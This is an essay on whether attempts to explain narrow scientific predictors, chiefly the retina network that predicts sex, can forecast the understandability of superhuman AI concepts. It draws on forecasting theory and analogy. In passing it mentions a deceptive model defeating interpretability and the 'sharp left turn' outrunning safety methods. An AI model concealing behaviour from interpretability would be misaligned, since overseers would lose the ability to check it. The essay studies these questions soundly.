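# Whether narrow scientific predictors can tell us if superhuman AI concepts will be understandable

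## The question and the terms it needs

Some neural networks predict a scientific quantity accurately from features that no scientist can name. In a much-cited example, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could pick out the man's about 97 times in 100. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed such pairs to 26 ophthalmologists in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), and the ophthalmologists picked out the man's eye 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

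A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the outputs match known answers, without anyone specifying which features of the input to use. So a network can be accurate without anyone knowing why, and scientists who want an explanation have to look for one afterwards.

Their successes and failures have become evidence in an argument about much more capable AI. Suppose future systems rely on concepts that no human being has. Will people be able to understand those concepts? Nobody can observe the answer yet, so people reach for the nearest past cases. Written out, the inference goes like this:

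1. Some neural networks predict a scientific quantity well from features that scientists could not name when the networks appeared.
2. Scientists have since tried to explain these networks, and the published attempts, with their outcomes, form a record.
3. The concepts of a general AI system that outperforms human experts will resemble those features in whatever decides whether people can understand them.
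4. Therefore the outcomes in the record are a guide to how well people will understand the concepts of such a system.

Few people dispute that the networks and the attempts exist. The argument depends mainly on the claim of resemblance, which is hard to check because superhuman AI systems exist only in part, if at all.

### Two readings of the same record

In 2017 nobody could say how a photograph of the retina reveals a person's sex. By 2023 Delavari and colleagues had a short list of differences between male and female retinas, mostly in the blood vessels, and had taught it to doctors in about 15 minutes. On the hopeful reading, the opacity was temporary, and with similar patience people will translate the concepts of superhuman systems too.

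Hopeful forecasters can also point to language models, which the retina researchers lacked. A language model can hold a conversation, keep track of what the listener has not followed, and adjust. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability to teach people superhuman concepts. They also describe a method that adds new words to a model's vocabulary, such as one for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ a little from what people mean by "good". The paper's examples, including a chess tutor that designs puzzles around a superhuman concept, are hypothetical. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one.

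Pessimists start from the same facts. The retina network only had to sort photographs into two groups, yet years of work have not fully explained how it does so. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study that builds on such predictions, still calls the responsible features elusive, even after researchers tried heat maps and quantitative analyses. Pessimists therefore expect networks that do harder tasks to be even more difficult to explain.

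In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Schwartz makes the pessimistic case. His example is the top quark, an unstable particle that physicists identify from the products of its decay. Traditionally, they look for signs they understand, such as evidence of a W boson (another particle) among those products. Neural networks trained on simulated data do significantly better. Physicists can extract a few understandable measurements from such a network, but the network always outperforms those measurements alone, and Schwartz thinks its power lies in that margin. He expects the margin to grow, and suspects that machines will find some concepts that "may never be understandable to human beings".

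Researchers can measure the leftover margin in any given case, so that part of Schwartz's argument is testable. His forecast that the margin will grow has less support. He compares the size of language models, which by his crude estimate grew about tenfold a year, with the ten million years our ancestors' brains took to triple. But a higher parameter count doesn't show that a network's concepts are stranger, and he offers no measurement of the margin growing over time.

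He is partly answering Mario Krenn and colleagues, who argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. Schwartz traces this idea to an old maxim that you understand something only if you can explain it to a child. He replies that the maxim works because a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on an evolutionary timescale. The disagreement depends on whether a good enough explainer can bridge a much larger gap in ability. Kim and colleagues are betting that it can, at least for a while.

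The two readings depend on different parts of the resemblance claim. The hopeful forecast requires that the concepts of general systems be no harder to understand than the features of a retina network, and the pessimistic forecast requires that they be no easier. A difference that makes general systems harder to explain therefore weakens only the hopeful forecast, while one that makes them easier to explain weakens only the pessimistic one. If nobody can work out whether a difference makes them harder or easier to explain, it weakens both forecasts. So anyone who points out a difference between the old cases and the new one also has to say which of these effects it has.

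### The terms

A *narrow scientific predictor* is a model trained to predict one quantity, or a small set of them, in one scientific domain. Poplin and colleagues built one for sex and smoking status and another for age, body mass index, blood pressure and a blood-sugar measure. "Narrow" refers to what the model predicts, and such a model can still be large. The network design they used had 22 million parameters. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, call such models oracles. Their leading example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures with superhuman accuracy but cannot directly provide a theory of how proteins fold.

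A *general system* is a model that developers train on broad data and people use for open-ended tasks, with no single target quantity. The large language models behind chat assistants are examples.

*Superhuman* means better than the best human experts at a task. The retina network was superhuman by this definition, but at a task ophthalmologists never train for. Chess programs pass a much harder test, because they beat people who have spent their lives practicing the game.

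A *machine concept* is a property that a model computes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, treats a concept as a unit of knowledge and distinguishes the concepts that people and the program share from those that only the program has. In the retina network, "male" is only the label on the answer. The machine concepts are the properties of the picture that the network uses to reach that answer, and there could be one or hundreds.

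An *anchor* is a human concept or measurable quantity that people can use to identify a machine concept. For example, one sex difference that Delavari and colleagues confirmed is that the area around the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is darker in men. They measured darkness by averaging the brightness of the pixels between the edge of the disc and a circle with 1.4 times its radius, after correcting for the photograph's overall brightness, so anyone with image software can check the result.

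Kaiser and colleagues think that people accept a new concept only if it refers to or modifies concepts they already have. Their invented word "barbarbar" means nothing until someone adds that a barbarbar is a mammal. They also cite Einstein's space-time, which he formed from the older ideas of space and time and a piece of geometry. If they are right, people could not grasp a machine concept with no connection to concepts they already know, and it would matter how many superhuman concepts are like that. Their argument concerns theories that scientists state in symbols, though, and people also learn from examples.

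### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To find a machine concept, researchers usually study a network's internal activity, the list of numbers, often thousands long, that one layer computes for a given input. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on those lists to test whether the network represents a particular concept. For example, to test whether a retina network represents the darkness of the ring around the optic disc, researchers measure the ring in several thousand photographs, sort the photographs into dark and light, run each through the network and record the activity, *h*. They then train the probe by finding one weight for each number in the list (together, *w*) and an offset *b*, such that *w·h + b* is above zero for dark rings and below zero for light ones. If the rule also works on new photographs, the activity contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.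 This alone doesn't make it a machine concept, because the network may not use the information. To find out, researchers alter the activity and see whether the output changes. A larger limit is that a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts that somebody already thought to look for.

A *sparse autoencoder* works without a concept chosen in advance. Single numbers in a layer often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks pack more properties into a layer than the layer has numbers. The autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activity list *h* as a far longer list *f*, with perhaps tens of thousands of entries, of which only a few dozen are above zero for any one input. It then rebuilds an approximation, *ĥ*, from *f*. In a common version, training minimises |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*Σ*f*ᵢ, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active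 entries, where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers call the entries features and try to label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Some features are easy to label, but others respond to inputs that share nothing anyone can name. An unanchored machine concept would look like this, but so would a feature from a poorly trained autoencoder. The rebuilding is also imperfect, so the features miss some of the network's activity.

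### Three levels of legibility

A machine concept is *legible* when people understand it at one of three levels: they can predict when it applies, describe it, or use it to do better themselves. A concept can be legible at one level but not another, as the dark ring shows.

Delavari and colleagues can describe the ring in a sentence and define it in a formula, but they warn that finding a feature does not guarantee that a doctor will easily learn it. So they separately tested whether ophthalmologists could learn to use the new differences. After a short lesson on these differences, including the ring, the ophthalmologists did significantly better than before. The lesson covered the differences together, so the result leaves open how much the ring alone contributed.

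The researchers in that study scored the doctors on identifying the patient's sex, not on predicting the network's answers, including its mistakes. A doctor could learn about the ring and beat chance at identifying sex, yet have no idea which photographs the network will get wrong.

People can also learn to use a concept before they can describe it. Schut and colleagues found that chess grandmasters got better at applying AlphaZero's concepts although nobody had given them new words for those concepts.

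Which level of understanding counts depends on what people want. A regulator may want to predict when a system will fail, a scientist writing a textbook wants a description, and a grandmaster may be content with winning more games.

### Three forecasts that sound like one

"People will understand superhuman concepts" could mean any of these:

- People will learn some superhuman concept.
- People will learn most of a system's concepts.
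- People will understand the particular concept behind a given important decision.

One success is enough to show that people can learn some superhuman concept, and Kim and colleagues describe the AlphaZero work as teaching superhuman chess concepts to grandmasters. Forecasting whether people can learn most such concepts requires counting them, and there is no settled way to do that. For example, a sparse autoencoder with a longer list of features will find more of them in the same network.

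The forecast about a given decision can fail even when the forecast about most concepts comes true. Suppose people understand 80% of a system's concepts and a decision draws on five chosen at random. The chance that people understand all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real chance could be lower or higher. It would be lower if Schwartz is right that a machine's advantage lies in the part that people cannot extract, because the decisions where a system outperforms people would then draw disproportionately on concepts people don't understand. It could be higher because people will work much harder to explain a decision that matters than a randomly chosen feature.

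Some of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from this ambiguity. Both can be right about the same system, because optimists tend to cite a case where somebody learned something, while pessimists tend to be talking about most concepts, or about the one that matters in a particular situation.

### Why the answer matters

Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, uses the term "legibility problem" for the risk that scientific knowledge generated by AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), he starts from chess, where players trust engines because the engines are clearly better than they are, even when nobody understands the moves. He doubts that science can work the same way, because a discovery has to become a therapy, a material or a policy to be useful, and that takes laboratories, clinics and regulators. Findings that nobody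 in those places can interpret would go unused.

Carter acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years, and scientists still do not fully understand how it works. This example is in tension with his claim that nobody can deploy a discovery they cannot interpret, because doctors did deploy metformin. He answers that the drug came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, and that AI-generated science may not follow that pattern. He wants investment in a "translation layer", software that would translate between AI science and human science. Such a layer would be very useful if people can learn most of what these systems find. If they can learn only a few showpieces, science would have to rely more on trials that establish that something works but not why.

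Carter's concern is whether people will understand what AI systems produce, which he separates from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside neural networks. The distinction matters for the inference from narrow predictors because explaining a narrow predictor mostly means explaining its internals. Anyone can read a retina network's output of "male" or "female", and the puzzle is how the network gets there. A general system, however, can output a theory. Kaiser and colleagues point out that a theorist, human or machine, can present an intelligible theory without disclosing how it encodes the ideas internally, just as scientists do not attach measurements of their brain activity to their papers. People might therefore understand the results of a system whose internals stay opaque, in which case failures to explain retina networks would be weaker evidence about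 whether superhuman concepts will be understandable. Researchers could also label every feature in a network and still be unable to follow a proof it produced.

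## When past cases support a forecast about a new kind of case

The argument from narrow scientific predictors to general systems is a forecast from past cases. Anyone who makes such a forecast has to choose which past cases to use and decide how to handle the ways the new case differs from them.

### Choosing the past cases

Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers his age die at a much higher rate than marathon runners his age, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. John Venn, the English logician, described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and an outcome will usually be more common in some of those classes than in others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing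 a class the reference class problem.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, advised basing a forecast on the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, so figures on 50-year-old smokers override figures on smokers in general. But if nobody has collected statistics on people like the marathon runner, the rule gives no answer, because neither of the two groups he belongs to contains the other.

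A superhuman general system likewise belongs with superhuman programs such as AlphaZero, with general systems such as today's language models, and with neural networks of every kind, including the retina network. The narrowest class, superhuman general systems, has few members or none, depending on how strictly one applies the definition.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem arises on every major interpretation of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that whatever we take probabilities to be, we still have to work out which objective facts should constrain our beliefs. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, someone who makes a great many predictions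 at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem across all of them, but cannot use those tools to solve it for an individual case. The tools are therefore little help here, because the question about superhuman concepts is close to a single prediction.

### Forecasting from a class

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information people can use to make a forecast. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar past cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. They found that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

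Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have missed many earlier deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. A planner thinks through the steps and finds each one manageable, but a single problem can delay the whole project. A building can be late because materials don't arrive, workers strike or the weather turns bad. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of causing a delay, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach", in which the planner asks how long similar projects usually take instead of thinking through the steps. This later became known as the outside view, or reference class forecasting.

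Hopeful forecasts about superhuman concepts, like building schedules, can underestimate the chance that at least one step will fail. For people to learn a model's concepts from it, the model has to cooperate, the learners have to follow, and somebody has to check that what they learned is what the model uses. Each step may be likely to succeed even though the whole sequence is much less likely to. Past attempts are useful because their results reflect whatever went wrong, including problems nobody would have predicted.

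Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off. For a new novel, Kahneman and Tversky compared three classes: all novels of the same general type, books on the same topic, and books by the same author. A broad class gives better statistics but may be too varied to support a useful forecast for this book. Books by the same author are the natural comparison, but there are few of them. Similarly, all attempts to explain neural networks would make a large and very mixed class, while attempts to explain networks that outperform experts at something experts practice would make a tiny one.

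They also suggested making unlike cases comparable by changing the quantity being predicted. Development projects in different technologies have very different costs, but it makes sense to compare the percentages by which they exceed their budgets. The equivalent here might be the leftover margin that Schwartz described for the top quark, expressed as a share of the network's advantage. Researchers could in principle compute that share for a retina network, a particle classifier and a chess program, whereas "did people understand it?" means something different in each case.

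Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically evaluated their procedure, and they thought some problems were so unusual that almost no distributional information exists for them, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. Someone who thinks superhuman concepts are similarly unusual will give the record of past cases little weight, whatever it contains.

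### What people mean by "outside view"

The term has since spread well beyond its original meaning. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people in the effective altruism community, where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, now use it for many methods. These include extrapolating a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. He wants people to drop the term and name the method they are using.

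His complaint applies to this topic. "The outside view is that science eventually explains things" might extrapolate a trend from the history of science. "The outside view is that alien machine concepts are science fiction" only expresses distrust of weirdness. "The outside view is that researchers partly explained the retina network" compares superhuman AI concepts with one past case. The evidence for reference class forecasting doesn't automatically support any of these, because most of it comes from settings where the new case is the same kind as the past ones, such as one more construction project.

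A reply to Kokotajlo's post suggests a rough test: a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. A network that reads retinal images and one that sorts particle collisions seem very different, but each has a fixed input, a fixed question and a known right answer. A general system has none of these, so an inference from such networks to a general system looks like an analogy. Philosophers have developed separate standards for judging analogies.

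### What makes an analogy good

In an argument from analogy, we conclude that a new case probably has a property because a known case has it and the two cases share other properties. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, we should expect them to agree in any further property with probability 0.9. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out, this count depends on how one divides up the properties, and the arguer will tend to list the similarities and leave out the differences. Some similarities are also irrelevant. Swans can have the same color and lines can have the same length, and these two relations obey the same logical rules, but we can't learn from the habits of swans whether equal lines come in groups.

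Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in the 1960s. The two cases must resemble each other in observable ways, the shared properties must be causally connected to the property being predicted, and the new case must not have been shown to lack an essential property of the known one. Later writers think that she was on the right track but asked for too much. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because they attracted electricity in the laboratory, and lightning and electricity agreed in twelve other respects. This was a good argument, even though he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to metal points. Whether a property is essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that don't matter to a particular argument about them.

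Paul Bartha, another philosopher, keeps the core of her account and states it as two conditions. First, the shared properties must be clearly connected to the outcome in the known case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that breaks it. For example, among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. To judge whether the cube likewise has the largest volume among boxes with a fixed surface area, Bartha would list what the proof for rectangles relies on and check whether any of it fails in three dimensions.

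Scientists have no proof that the retina network had to be partly explicable, but they know something about how the explanation worked. Ophthalmologists already had names for the optic disc and the blood vessels, the researchers could measure brightness with ordinary software, and every photograph came with the patient's recorded sex. Any argument from the retina case to a general system has to show that similar conditions hold there. It matters much less that both systems are neural networks, because that is not what made the dark ring easy to describe.

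Differences can also strengthen an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some scientists cite as a reason to think that Mars could have supported life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica than it is today. But because cold works against life, the case for life is stronger on ancient Mars. A general system's ability to answer questions about itself might strengthen an analogy in the same way, since people managed to explain some of the retina network without that help.

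The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test for analogies will work, and argues that each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, calls this position minimalist. In practice, Norton and Bartha would both have a forecaster find out why past explanations succeeded.

### Evolution and AI training

One dispute about AI development is over the connection between a past case and a new one. Some people who worry about AI expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities across many domains that outruns the methods for keeping it safe. They often cite human evolution, in which natural selection slowly produced human brains and human abilities then grew enormously within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

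Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls evolution a "very bad reference class" for AI training because he thinks the explosion in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it dies with them, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture removed that bottleneck. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, he estimates that culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI training has no such bottleneck, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than billions of short-lived learners whose knowledge is thrown away.

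In Bartha's terms, Pope has found a difference that breaks the connection between the shared properties and the outcome. If his account of the mechanism is right, listing more similarities between evolution and AI training won't strengthen the analogy. A defender of the analogy could reply that Pope's mechanism is too specific, and that the relevant fact is that a simple search process can produce a learner far more capable than itself. The disagreement is then about what caused the outcome in the human case, and evidence can bear on that.

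Pope goes further and says that if the mechanism doesn't carry over, nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. That would follow only for someone certain about the mechanism. Someone 80% confident in his account should still give the evolutionary case some weight. Rejecting the analogy also removes only one reason to expect sudden progress, and doesn't give a reason to expect smooth progress. Pope himself thinks that AI could improve very quickly by another route, for example if AI systems start contributing to AI research.

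### Discounting past cases and shifting the forecast

Pope thinks the difference he points to makes past cases uninformative about a general system. Most other differences will only either leave a forecaster unsure how far to trust the past cases or suggest that the new case is harder or easier. These two situations call for different corrections.

Suppose researchers have tried to explain *n* networks and succeeded with *s* of them. A forecaster can conveniently write a prior belief about the success rate as Beta(*a*, *b*), a probability distribution that is equivalent to having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. Under Beta(1, 1), every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the *n* real cases, the estimated chance of success in the next one is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

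This estimate counts a past case as fully as it would count a case of the new kind. A *relevance discount* counts it as a fraction *w* of a case, so that the estimate becomes

(*a* + *ws*)/(*a* + *b* + *wn*).

Suppose 6 of 10 past attempts succeeded and *a* = *b* = 1. With *w* = 1, the estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. If the forecaster counts each past case as only 0.3 of a case, the estimate is 2.8/5, or 0.56, so cutting the relevance of the evidence by 70% hardly changes it.

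The formula is a weighted average of the prior estimate, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the success rate in the record, *s*/*n*. The weight on the record is *wn*/(*a* + *b* + *wn*), so lowering *w* pulls the result towards the prior estimate. The estimate fell in this example because the prior estimate was 0.5. For an optimist who started with Beta(9, 1), a prior estimate of 0.9, it would have risen from 0.75 at full weight to 0.83 at *w* = 0.3. For a pessimist who started with Beta(1, 9), it would have fallen from 0.35 to 0.22. Discounting alone therefore doesn't determine whether the estimate rises or falls. It widens the gap between people who already disagree and makes each of them less sure. For the forecaster with the Beta(1, 1) prior, the standard deviation of the success rate grows from about 0.14 to 0.20.

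A *directional shift* adjusts a forecast for a difference whose effect is known. If the chance of success is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The forecaster adds a number *δ* to the log-odds, negative if the difference makes the new concepts harder to understand and positive if it makes them easier. Adding *δ* multiplies the odds by e^*δ*. If the forecaster thinks a difference halves the odds, *δ* is about −0.69, and an estimate of 0.58 (odds of 1.4) falls to 0.41 (odds of 0.7). If the difference doubles the odds, the estimate rises to 0.74.

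Using log-odds keeps the result between 0 and 1 and lets the forecaster add several shifts if the differences act independently. The same shift changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. For example, halving the odds lowers an estimate of 0.95 only to about 0.90. A forecaster can also apply both corrections, first discounting the record and then shifting the result.

The size of *δ* is a judgment about the particular case, and Kahneman and Tversky found that people give too much weight to case-specific information. Forecasters should therefore base each shift on a difference that someone could in principle test, and keep the shift small if nobody has tested it.

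### When a failure outweighs a success

The discount formula gives successes and failures equal weight. This is reasonable when the past cases and the new one are equally hard. If the past cases were easier, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, just as failing an easy exam is stronger evidence about a student's ability than passing it.

To put numbers on this, suppose that translating machine concepts into human terms is either generally feasible, including for general systems, or not. If it is, an attempt to explain a narrow predictor succeeds with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the attempt still succeeds with probability 0.6, because narrow predictors are easy and many of them give way even in a world where harder systems would not. By Bayes' rule, each outcome multiplies the odds of general feasibility by the probability of that outcome if translation is feasible, divided by its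 probability if translation is not:

- A success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.
- A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is the same as dividing them by 4.

Someone who starts at 50% moves to 60% after one success and to 20% after one failure. It takes more than three successes to offset one failure, so a record of past attempts raises the odds only if more than about 77% of them succeeded.

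With these numbers, the made-up record of 6 successes in 10 multiplies the odds by 1.5⁶/4⁴, or about 0.044, and lowers the forecaster's probability from 50% to roughly 4%. Six in ten is the success rate expected if translation were not generally feasible. The earlier estimate of 0.58 came from the same record, but it was the chance that one more attempt of the same kind succeeds, which can be high even if general systems are not feasible. The 4% is also far too confident, because the calculation treats the ten attempts as independent, although researchers often share methods and data, and takes the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 as known.

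The asymmetry reverses if the past cases were harder than the new one. Suppose researchers succeed in translating a narrow predictor with probability 0.4 if translation is generally feasible and 0.1 if it is not. A success then multiplies the odds that translation is feasible by 4, and a failure divides them by 1.5. Under these assumptions, the record of 6 successes in 10 would make a forecaster almost certain that translation is feasible. In general, a failure carries more weight than a success when the two probabilities of success add up to more than 1, and less weight when they add up to less than 1.

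Before counting past cases, a forecaster has to decide whether narrow predictors were easier or harder to explain than general systems will be. A network that makes predictions from retinal images has only one task, which may make it easier to explain, but it can't answer questions about itself, which may make it harder.

Missing cases matter too, because researchers are more likely to publish an explanation than an abandoned attempt. If half of all failures go unpublished, and the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 hold for all attempts, the published success rates become about 0.95 and 0.75. A published success then multiplies the odds by only about 1.26, and a published failure divides them by 4.75.

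The forecaster also has to decide what counts as success. The retina lesson that Delavari and colleagues gave to doctors is a success by a loose standard and a failure if the goal is a complete account of the network. The stricter goal requires lower probabilities than 0.9 and 0.6, because a complete account is harder to reach whether or not translation is generally feasible. The probabilities might be closer to 0.4 and 0.1, and the failure would divide the odds by 1.5 instead of 4.

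## What happened when scientists tried to explain narrow predictors

Scientists have spent more than eight years trying to explain the retina network and have partly succeeded. People also cite networks that predict earthquake aftershocks, patients' race, planetary orbits and protein shapes, but those cases ended quite differently from one another. A model with two adjustable numbers could replace the aftershock network, while biologists still have no usable explanation of the protein network.

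### Replicating the retina result

Most studies that predict sex from retinal photographs report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen man's photograph as more male than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. Poplin and colleagues' network scored 0.97. Accuracy, the share of photographs a network classifies correctly, is usually lower than the AUC.

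Some researchers still doubted the result. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated it and that Poplin's group had not shared its model. Meanwhile, ophthalmologists were guessing at explanations, from the thickness of the choroid (a layer of blood vessels behind the retina) to traces of mascara. If the cue had been mascara, the model would not have been detecting a feature of the eye.

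Dieck and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it identified sex correctly in 82.9% of new photographs. If the network's scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91. A year later, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 from 173,819 UK Biobank photographs in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. The team were clinicians who wrote no code and let a Google tool design the network. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% on UK Biobank photographs to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

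*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore, and reported an AUC of 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 per person. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs of a mixed group of patients and reported a lower AUC of 0.80.

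None of these networks matched the 0.97 that Poplin's group reached, but that group trained on about 1.78 million photographs, ten times as many as Korot's. The signal has appeared in several countries and with different cameras, so it is probably not a quirk of one dataset.

### Where the networks look

Researchers first looked for the parts of the photograph that mattered. The usual tool is a heat map, which colours the areas that contributed most to the network's answer. Poplin and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of photographs and the blood vessels in 71%. Dieck and colleagues tested this more directly by moving a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recording how the network's score changed at every position. The area around the optic disc gave a strong signal in 80% of the photographs, and the centre of the macula, the region responsible for sharp vision,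 did so in about half.

Korot and colleagues emphasise the fovea, the pit at the centre of the macula. At Moorfields, their network was right about 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with foveal disease. But it had trained mostly on healthy eyes, so it might have done worse on diseased ones whichever region it relied on.

Betzler and colleagues emphasise the optic disc. The AUC dropped to 0.69 on the 649 of their photographs where the disc was out of the frame. That comparison is also confounded, because these photographs show the outer retina, where the networks did worst anyway. An AUC of 0.69 is still well above guessing, so some of the information must lie outside the disc.

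Ilanchezian et al. (2021) judged that heat maps had only tentatively linked predictions of sex from retinal photographs to the optic disc, the macula and the blood vessels. They built a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so that researchers can see how much each patch contributed. Most of the evidence for "male" came from the disc and most of the evidence for "female" from the macula, but they could not say how either region differed between the sexes. A heat map has the same limit, since it can show that the disc matters but not whether its size, colour or outline does.

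### What differs between the retinas

A group led by Takehiro Yamashita at Kagoshima University in Japan studied known features of the eye instead of trying to explain a network. In 2020 the group took 111 photographs of young adults and measured about 40 properties that eye doctors already had names for, such as the angles of the main vessels and the color around the optic disc. They combined these to predict sex using ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty that keeps the weights small, because with so few photographs the weights could otherwise fit noise. The AUC was 0.78. According to the summary in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, the women's optic discs were more oval, their retinas reflected more green and blue light, and one of their main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

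The artery finding has a plausible anatomical explanation. Earlier scans had suggested that women's eyeballs are shaped slightly more like rugby balls than men's, which would bring the upper and lower vessels closer together.

Delavari and colleagues raised two objections to Yamashita's study. First, Yamashita's group tested all of its measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 40 tests of properties that don't differ would still yield about two false positives. Second, the measurements came from clinical knowledge, so nobody knows whether a neural network uses any of them. A regression that predicts sex from vessel angles explains something about retinas, but it may not explain the network.

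In a letter replying to Yamashita's paper, Dieck and colleagues used their network to test hypotheses, including one about the X chromosome. Women usually have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one of them off, so a woman's retina is a patchwork of cells using different copies. If the network detected this patchwork, it should fail on women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome. The network classified 33 of 36 retinal photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers dropped the hypothesis.

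They also marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs to see whether size or the distance between the two could distinguish the sexes, but the distributions for men and women largely overlapped. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed that the angle between vessels leaving the disc correlated with sex. So they reached a conclusion similar to Yamashita's by a different method. They found no color difference, probably because they had adjusted every photograph's colors before training, which removes most of any such difference.

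Delavari and colleagues designed their 2023 study to avoid the problem of testing many ideas on the same data. They looked at heat maps and at pictures altered to make the network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible. In the "male" versions, thick vessel-like tubes appeared and the disc became more prominent. From these impressions they wrote 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, tested them on 100 new photographs, and retested the nine that survived on another 400. Five held up: male retinas had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, the vessels covered more of one quadrant, and the ring around the disc was darker.

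The differences between men and women are small, and they shrank on the second test. The gap in the number of vessel branches was 1.07 standard deviations in the first set and 0.27 in the second. The difference in disc size, which had looked strong, was no longer significant. The gap in the brightness of the dark ring was 0.24 standard deviations. If brightness follows a bell curve in each sex, a man's ring is darker than a woman's in about 57% of random pairs, so a doctor who measured the ring perfectly and used nothing else would do only slightly better than chance.

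The ring may be the same as Yamashita's finding about green and blue light, measured differently. Converting a photograph to grey usually gives the green channel the most weight, so a retina that reflects less green light would look darker in the grey image.

### Teaching people to do it

Delavari and colleagues tested ophthalmologists on pairs of photographs, so the scores can be compared with an AUC. After a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, the ophthalmologists' score rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. A second group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did about as well, going from 52.0% to 66.2%.

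Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Professionals need long experience, but when researchers identified the distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices soon did as well as the professionals. On this view, the cue is hard to find, but almost anyone can learn it quickly once it is known. This supports the hopeful forecast, because someone only has to find a cue once.

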